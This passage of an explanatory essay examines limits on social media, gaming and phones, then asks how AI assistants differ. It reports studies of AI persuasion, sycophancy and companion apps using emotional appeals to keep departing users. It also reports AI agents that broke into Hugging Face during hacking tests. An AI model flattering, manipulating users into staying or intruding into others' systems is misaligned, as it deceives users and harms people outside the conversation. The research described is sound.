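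The post lists eggs from caged hens among the cheap goods that people keep buying even though they disapprove of how farmers produce them. The European Union banned the old battery cages in 2012, which stopped farmers there from using them to undercut each other.

### Australia's age limit

Rules that cover everyone at once can do what a lone user can't, if they work. Australia has run the largest test of such rules. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, but platforms risk fines of up to A$99 million, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government*.

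The regulator's own evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026), surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents shortly before or around the time the rules began, and again about three months later.

| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
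| Children who agreed that those without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents who didn't know that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's use fell only slightly, and most reported little or no change in their wellbeing. Weak enforcement seems to be the main reason. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age.

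Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act on adolescents' social media use*. Their study followed 408 young people aged 12 to 17, and more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but one of the most common checks was a question asking their age, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026).

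Barnes and colleagues also looked for a jump in social media use at age 16, when the restriction ends, and found insufficient evidence of one. This comparison can miss the benefit that matters most in a collective trap. If 15-year-olds leave a platform, their 16-year-old friends have less reason to stay, so use could fall at both ages. But so many under-16s stayed that this effect can't have been large.

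A half-enforced ban may do little, as the class of 21 shows. The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth. If a fifth of a student's 20 classmates leave the app, 16 remain, and she would lose $4 by leaving but only $2 by staying. A child who obeys the ban while her friends ignore it may be worse off than before.

The answers about missing out and parental pressure are more encouraging, because these pressures keep people in the trap. Both improved before use had changed much. However, the survey had no comparison group, and publicity around the law may have changed what people said. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who began the campaign for the law, told CBS News that children would find ways around it but would use social media less than they would without a community standard (*Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*). The figures so far modestly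 support his prediction.

### Gaming hours and school days

China has limited children's gaming more strictly. A 2019 rule allowed minors 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. Since 2021, they have been allowed to play online games only from eight to nine in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Because players must register under their real names, gaming companies know which accounts belong to children. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of the time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4 percent in September 2020 to 0.7 percent a year later.

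That figure counts only children who play on their own accounts, so it leaves out a boy who borrows his grandmother's. In a 2023 study of the earlier rule, David Zendle and colleagues examined playing records from more than two billion accounts and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. But the records didn't show players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. The 2021 rule is also much stricter than the one they studied. One advantage of a fixed hour is that friends can all play at the same time, so nobody misses a game by obeying.

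School phone bans cover a whole group of friends too, and teachers can see whether pupils comply. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia prohibited or restricted phones in schools, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. The results are mixed. In a 2025 study of 30 English schools, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues found that pupils at schools with strict rules used their phones less at school but not less overall, and had no better wellbeing than pupils elsewhere. The schools had chosen their own policies, so the strict schools may have differed from the others in other ways.

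A randomised trial of nearly 17,000 college students in India gives better evidence about learning. Alp Sungu and colleagues reported in 2025 that collecting phones before class raised grades slightly, by 0.086 standard deviations. Students who had experienced the ban became more supportive of such rules, as one would expect if they had been in a trap and liked being out of it, though they may just have got used to the ban.

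### Making firms responsible

A court can change how firms design their products without telling people how long to use them. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in total to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. She argued that the platforms' design had made her use compulsive and damaged her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

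Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but the trial was a test case for many similar claims. According to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*, social media companies in the United States have settled lawsuits totalling billions without admitting wrongdoing. One $6 million award means little to Meta, but thousands could make a feature unprofitable.

Lawmakers have also begun to regulate companion chatbots, AI programs designed to act as a friend or partner. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also tell her at least every three hours to take a break and remind her that she isn't talking to a person. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft, published in December 2025, called for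 a reminder after two hours of continuous use and told providers not to make dependence a design goal.

Australia's parliament went further on 25 November 2026 with a law that requires online services, including AI chatbots, to prevent harm to their users. Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026) reports that firms will have to assess in writing which of their features could lead to addictive behaviour. According to a law firm's analysis, they must also protect minors from material that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages them to depend on it in place of human relationships. The duty will probably not apply until December 2027.

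These chatbot rules mainly address influence advantage rather than collective traps, and they are most justified for children. A girl loses little when her classmate has an AI companion and she doesn't, so she can usually give hers up alone if she has the self-control.

### People who were managing well

Limits like these also apply to people who have no problem. The retired man who plays games for five hours a day would lose something he planned his life around if China's gaming hours applied to him. Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for more than a fifth of the people they studied. In the student experiment, 40 percent of the TikTok users would not have paid anything for their campus to be without the app.

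A majority vote doesn't answer this objection. Suppose that 12 of the 21 students lose $2 a week from the app and the other nine gain $3. A vote to remove it would pass by 12 to nine, but the class would lose $27 a week and gain only $24. In the student experiment, the average value that users put on removing TikTok was clearly positive, which suggests that the people it harms would gain more in total from its removal than its fans would lose. Even so, a student who runs a small business through TikTok could lose from its removal. For Instagram the average was only $6. Bursztyn and colleagues themselves doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense.

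Noah Jones, who was 15 when Australia's age limit began, is a witness in a High Court challenge to it. He told CBS News that social media is "the modern town square" and that the law unfairly shuts him out of it. The government's lawyer called the burden "indirect and modest" because children can still see some content without an account. The court held hearings in November 2026 and has not yet ruled. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small links between social media and adolescents' mental health, while many adolescents consider social media critical to their social lives.

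That last fact can support either side. A teenager may find social media critical because she values it or because everyone she knows is there, and in the second case she might be glad if they all left. Adults' answers can't settle which reason applies. Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) found that 82 percent of Australian adults support the restrictions, with lower support among daily social media users (79 percent) than among those who used it less often (90 percent). But adults give up nothing under the rule, whereas the college students were judging their own loss.

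Stricter enforcement would also burden people outside the trap. Three researchers, whose argument Khaama Press summarises, warn that tougher age checks could force more people to hand over identity documents and push young users to parts of the internet with less moderation. They would prefer rules on addictive design and data collection. But if Australia leaves its checks as weak as they are, the children who comply will keep giving up social media without getting the intended benefit.

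Some limits avoid much of this conflict. A school ban applies only at school, and a group of friends can agree to leave an app without stopping anyone else from using it. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports that the country's new law will require platforms to let people choose a feed without personalised recommendations. Anyone who likes the recommendations can keep them. Regulators could also stop platforms from hiding comments and threads from people without accounts, which would make leaving easier without taking anything away from those who stay. None of these measures would help a 14-year-old whose whole year group is on Snapchat every evening. For her, an age limit that platforms really enforced might be worth the loss of her account, but the eSafety Commissioner has not yet asked children whether they want one.

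## Where do comparisons with phones and game engines fail for AI?

Rules like Australia's age limit cover products people have used for years. AI assistants are newer, so people guess how well they will cope with them by comparing them with chess engines or phones. The table compares the three on five features that affect how well someone can manage their use.

| | Game engine | Social media feed | AI assistant |
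|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do better than the user? | Plays one board game | Picks posts and videos that will hold her attention | Many tasks, including writing, explaining, coding and arguing |
| Does it affect her wish to use it? | Barely, except by being right | Yes, and firms test designs for this purpose | It can, but products differ widely |
| How easily can she stop? | Easily, unless she plays professionally | Less easily, because of habit and because her friends are there | Easily if she uses it for fun, less easily if her work or studies depend on it |
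| How much of her life does it cover? | One hobby | Leisure, news and friendships | Potentially work, study, decisions and feelings |
| Does it act when nobody is using it? | No | It sends notifications | It can, if someone has set it a task |

Chess engines that outplay people were easy to live with for reasons that had little to do with their strength, so people's success in managing them doesn't support the hopeful prediction that they will manage AI too. Nobody designed Stockfish to make Ruth want another game, and it is no use to her outside chess. An AI assistant may affect both her wish to use it and large parts of her life. Even in chess, club players who had a button for the best move pressed it more and more, and learned less.

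The pessimistic prediction rests on the unproven assumption that AI must keep people using it at least as well as a feed does, because AI can talk and a feed can only select content. People keep using a feed partly because a firm designed it for that and partly because their friends are there, and neither is necessarily true of an assistant that drafts cover letters. The prediction also overstates how badly people manage their phone use. Even by the larger estimate from Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems account for less than a third of social media use.

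It therefore takes experiments to find out whether AI assistants have an influence advantage. Researchers have tested AI's ability to change people's minds much more thoroughly than its ability to keep them talking.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI models with human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

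The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 online workers to find the best amateurs. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose which proposals everyone would argue about and did about eight hours of paid research. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did compared with the AI.

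| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

No individual did better than the AI's average, once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person.

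For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation but became only 1 point more persuasive, which could have been chance. Chess players seem to have gained more from practising against computers, though they had years to do it.

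The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds.

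Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Ruth can't count on noticing when an AI is misleading her, but she could ask for short answers, or read one argument and come back to it the next day. That might remove much of the advantage, although in the experiment the researchers, not the participants, imposed the limit.

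In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude raised them by 21 pence. The canvassers had to work by text, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may be more or less persuasive when they can speak or meet face to face.

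Most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. In September 2026, the researchers contacted people again, five to ten months after they had discussed a policy. Those who talked to an AI had initially moved by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. The effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. Someone who talks to an AI every day might keep renewing the effect, but the researchers haven't tested repeated conversations.

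### Persuading people to stay

AI's success at persuading people about politics or charity is not evidence that it can persuade them to keep using AI. In these studies, the researchers told the models to change people's minds on a set subject and paid the participants. Agreeing with a policy also differs from opening an app. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effect on attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and in which conversations with a lot of information were less effective at getting people to act.

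The most direct evidence on prolonging use comes from companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that people often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it, with farewells in between 11 and 23 percent of the conversations checked on three services. A goodbye lets the firm's software detect that the user is about to leave while it can still reply.

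The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. On each app, an AI model played the user 200 times, exchanging four messages and then saying goodbye. Five of the apps made an emotional appeal to stay or ignored the goodbye in an average of 37 percent of these conversations. The rates ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to support wellbeing, never did either. Two of the researchers decided which replies counted, and they included mild ones such as surprise that the user was leaving already.

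To find out whether the appeals work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five appeals modelled on those in the apps. People could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

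| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Text describing the companion grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
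| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every appeal kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to fourteenfold, but the baseline was almost zero, and the most effective appeal added 82 seconds. By comparison, Omar spends an hour and a half on his video app. Much of the extra conversation was also people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to an appeal, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many did so politely, as they might with an acquaintance who kept trying to make them stay.

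People who stayed longer didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The promise of one more thing worked by making them curious, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It is probably the most worrying appeal, because it held people longest without making them more inclined to quit. The pleas and the grabbed arm put people off, so a firm that used them might lose customers.

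These experiments show that a chatbot can delay someone who has decided to leave. They don't show whether she will come back the next day, or whether the appeals will still work after she has heard them twenty times. They also don't cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, which the researchers left out because nobody markets them mainly as companions.

### Does flattery bring people back?

A chatbot could also bring people back by being pleasant to talk to. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models approved of the user's actions about 50 percent more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people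 ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posters the forum had judged to be wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI that researchers had set either to take their side or not to. On a seven-point scale, people whose AI took their side were about 1 point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to use it again.

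This is evidence that flattery can make people want to return, and it concerns the kind of conversation Ruth had about her sister. But people reported only what they intended to do, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether they did it.

A larger experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had a different result. In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, which included how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how many dull tasks to take on for pay. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, after talking to a more sycophantic one, or without any chat.

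The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who didn't chat. People who had talked to the chatbot also got closer to the right answer on tasks that had one. Of 249 academics asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further the way they already leaned.

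The most likely explanation is that a flattering answer can still contain something the person hadn't thought of. Somebody who wants to invest cautiously already knows the case for caution, so one argument against it may influence her more than three in favour. The more sycophantic chatbot moved people back towards the middle less, but even it didn't make them more extreme than people who had decided alone.

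People also did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. The share who wanted the same chatbot for a later task was 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took people's side with one that didn't, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount of flattery with more of it. People may dislike hearing that they were wrong and still not want more praise than today's models give. The topics also differed. Few people's pride is at stake in a hypothetical portfolio, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm in matters that touch on a person's identity, such as politics or a personal quarrel.

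Before each decision in their experiment, participants also said whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that task or save the chat for a later one. The researchers acted on the answer for a random 1 percent of people, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. People tended to ask for the chatbot in tasks where they later found the conversation more useful. They wanted it more for tasks that were complicated or had a right answer, and less for moral ones.

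That looks like sensible self-management, at least over a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about longer periods, because a user can get a useful answer now and still lose a skill as a result.

### Asking AI whether to use AI

Unlike a chess engine or a social media feed, an AI assistant will give users a considered answer if they ask whether they rely on it too much. That answer could help or mislead them.

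An AI assistant could help because people are poor judges of their own reliance, as shown by the participants who misremembered what they had asked AI for. An assistant with access to Ruth's old conversations could tell her that she has asked it to settle nine disagreements with her sister since March. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest that it might mention something she had overlooked.

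The danger is that Ruth would rely on the assistant's judgement when deciding whether to use it less. When Omar considers deleting his video app, he does the thinking himself, and the app influences him only by making him want to watch. If Ruth has got into the habit of bringing her decisions to the assistant, she will probably bring this one as well, and bad advice about cutting down could then keep her relying on the assistant that gave it.

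The answer Ruth gets may depend a lot on how she asks. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. If that holds here, telling it "I think my use is fine" will bring up more reasons why it is fine, and telling it "I think I should cut down" will bring up more reasons to cut down. This bias favours whatever Ruth already thinks, so it doesn't necessarily favour more use.

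A bias towards more use would be harder to spot. The firm behind the assistant may gain if Ruth keeps using it, and participants in the persuasion experiments were bad at telling true claims from false ones. Ruth can protect herself a little by asking the assistant for the best case on each side, and more by asking someone with nothing to gain, such as a friend, or by trying a week without the assistant. None of these experiments tested what assistants advise people about their own use of AI. Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing users with different habits to several assistants and comparing the advice with that of a panel of counsellors or teachers.

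### Habits and norms need time

Chess players had decades to adjust to engines. The rule against consulting an engine during a game made sense throughout, because engines got stronger but kept doing the same thing.

AI's abilities change faster and in more directions than those of phones or game engines. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 debating system that couldn't match professional debaters, and a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average. By the time their experiments ended in May 2026, AI had beaten former world debating champions by text. Someone who decided in 2023 that it was safe to talk politics with a chatbot because it wasn't especially convincing may have kept doing so long after that reason stopped being true.

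Caution about AI can also become outdated. A programmer who gave up AI after reading that it slowed people down in early 2025 may now be losing time. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, seemingly mainly because it was more useful rather than more flattering. People who want to manage their use of AI well therefore have to keep revisiting decisions that a chess player could make once.

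A firm can also change a product while people are relying on it. When Replika removed a feature for erotic role play, users reported reactions that resembled grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. The users' own preferences hadn't changed. Social media firms also redesign their apps, but users seldom react to a new layout as if they had lost a partner.

Shared norms form more slowly than personal habits. Friends know roughly what they think of someone who checks his phone at dinner, but they have had much less time to work out whether it is rude to let an AI write a condolence letter, or whether a student who asks an AI for an outline has done her own essay. Without such norms, people have to decide alone how to use AI, and other people's disapproval does little to help them stick to their decisions.

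### People who never chose to use AI

Self-management protects people only from technology they use themselves. Ruth's game engine can't affect her neighbour. A social media feed can, if enough of the neighbour's friends use it, but it mostly affects the people who open it.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can harm people who have never used one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. People whose records are stored on a company's server can't protect them by using AI less, so they depend on those who build, test and supervise the agents, and those who make the rules for them.

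AI can also talk to people who don't know they are using it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Someone who has deleted every AI app from her phone may still answer one of these messages. A label might not help her much, since Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research which found that people were no less persuaded by messages labelled as AI-generated.

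For now, few such conversations are likely to match the ones in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get people to discuss something by text for 14 minutes without paying them, and most people who get a message from a stranger about tax policy will ignore it. This limits the danger whether or not people have self-control. Personal restraint is the wrong way to address this problem, as it is for competitive pressure and collective traps.

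### An assistant can take instructions

Some differences favour AI. A user can tell an AI assistant to give her hints before answers, to stop after three questions, or to point out when she drifts from what she said she wanted to do. Omar can't give his video app instructions like these, such as to show him one clip and then ask whether he has done his packing.

Models do respond to instructions like these. To make their chatbot more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann added one sentence telling it to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning and in their reasons. This roughly doubled its bias towards arguments on the user's side, from 29 percentage points to 59. An instruction to challenge the user might reduce that bias just as well, though they didn't try one.

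In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for the kind of lapse Omar has. The user types what she means to do, such as "study", and the assistant asks up to two questions to clarify this. An AI model then checks her screen every two seconds and scores how far it departs from her aim. If she drifts off task, she gets a polite notification, which she can dismiss. If the assistant has misjudged her, she can correct it, and it uses the correction in future.

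An assistant that reads the screen could solve a problem that makes ordinary blockers frustrating. One person the researchers interviewed had to switch off a blocker to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time. A blocker can only allow or forbid YouTube, while the assistant can in principle tell a lecture from a music video. On test recordings of people's computer use, it judged correctly about 88 percent of the time.

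The researchers tried it with 22 people over three weeks. Each person also used a version that only reminded them of their aim and one that only recorded what they did.

| | AI assistant | Simple reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time off task | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| People's rating of how well they kept to their intention | 4.44 | 4.23 |
| People's rating of how absorbed they were | 3.74 | 3.34 |

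The difference in time off task comes to nearly four minutes per hour at the computer. That is useful if it lasts, and the comparison with a simple reminder suggests that the benefit came from more than stating an aim. But an AI model also estimated who was off task, and it may have made some of the same mistakes as the assistant. People's own ratings improved by much less.

Participants complained about the number of notifications and about wrong judgements. They also had to let software watch their screens, which many people would refuse on a computer they use for banking or other people's medical records. The nudge is easy to dismiss, too. HabitLab's users gradually stopped choosing the settings that worked, and three weeks is too short to show whether Choi and colleagues' users would do the same.

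Ruth can also give an assistant an instruction and cancel it in her next message, as a student can with a hints-only rule. A developer could delay such changes until the next day, as Phone Dashboard did. But the delay would need to be enforced through the settings rather than in the conversation, where a user may well talk the assistant into lifting it.

### What developers say about dependence

AI developers have to decide how attached users should be to their product, which a chess engine's programmers never had to do. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says its assistant, Claude, should avoid flattery and should not encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Anthropic wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

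Under the document, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said that she wants to get better at programming, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

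This is close to the test for a self-control problem, so it has the same weakness when using AI has changed what a person wants. The example also depends on the programmer having mentioned her goal. A student who never says he hopes to learn will often get the answer straight away.

OpenAI has made similar commitments. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes its public rules for how its models should behave, the company says it intends to design for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company now treats emotional reliance as a safety risk and trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment to it. Clinicians helped OpenAI define unhealthy attachment.

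Social media companies seldom promised anything so specific, and outsiders can check a product against a published standard. But a statement of intent isn't evidence of what the product does. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. It also lets other businesses build on Claude and adjust its usual behaviour within limits, so someone may use the same model in an app that presents it quite differently.

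### Practice and incentives

The evidence shows that AI models flatter users despite their makers' aims. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 11 that took users' side more often than people did. Conlon and Schwardmann later sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no clear increase in this bias since 2024, so the companies don't seem to be competing to flatter people more.

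Models can learn to flatter from training on users' ratings, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Cheng and colleagues warn that this preference rewards developers for leaving the flattery in. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because users who tried it seemed to like it.

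The episode supports both sides. A firm with a stated policy against flattery released a flattering model because it did well on the firm's measurements. But the firm reversed the change within a week, after public complaints, which social media firms have not usually done with features that hold people's attention.

How a company earns money affects whether it gains from dependence. An AI company pays for the computing behind every answer, so a subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks for five hours a day may be less profitable than one who asks two questions and renews each month. That is a better incentive than a social media feed's, though the company still gains if subscribers feel unable to cancel. Advertising rewards time spent, as it does on social media, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. Companies that charge other businesses by the amount of text also earn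 more when people use their models more.

Evidence from companion apps suggests that the source of income alone doesn't determine how often an app appeals to departing users to stay. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts when De Freitas and colleagues tested them. PolyBuzz and Talkie made these appeals more than half the time, but Chai made them least often of the five apps that used them. Replika had no adverts and still made them after 31 percent of goodbyes. Flourish, which never made them, sold no premium extras at the time and is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal form includes a stated social purpose. One app isn't enough to establish whether legal form, income or the designers' intentions made the difference.

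None of the studies described here ran a similar goodbye test on ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini, although it would require little more than an account and a few hundred goodbye messages. It is harder for outsiders to measure whether people return more often than they want to. The companies have records that could show this, including how often people return the morning after telling an assistant that they want to use it less.
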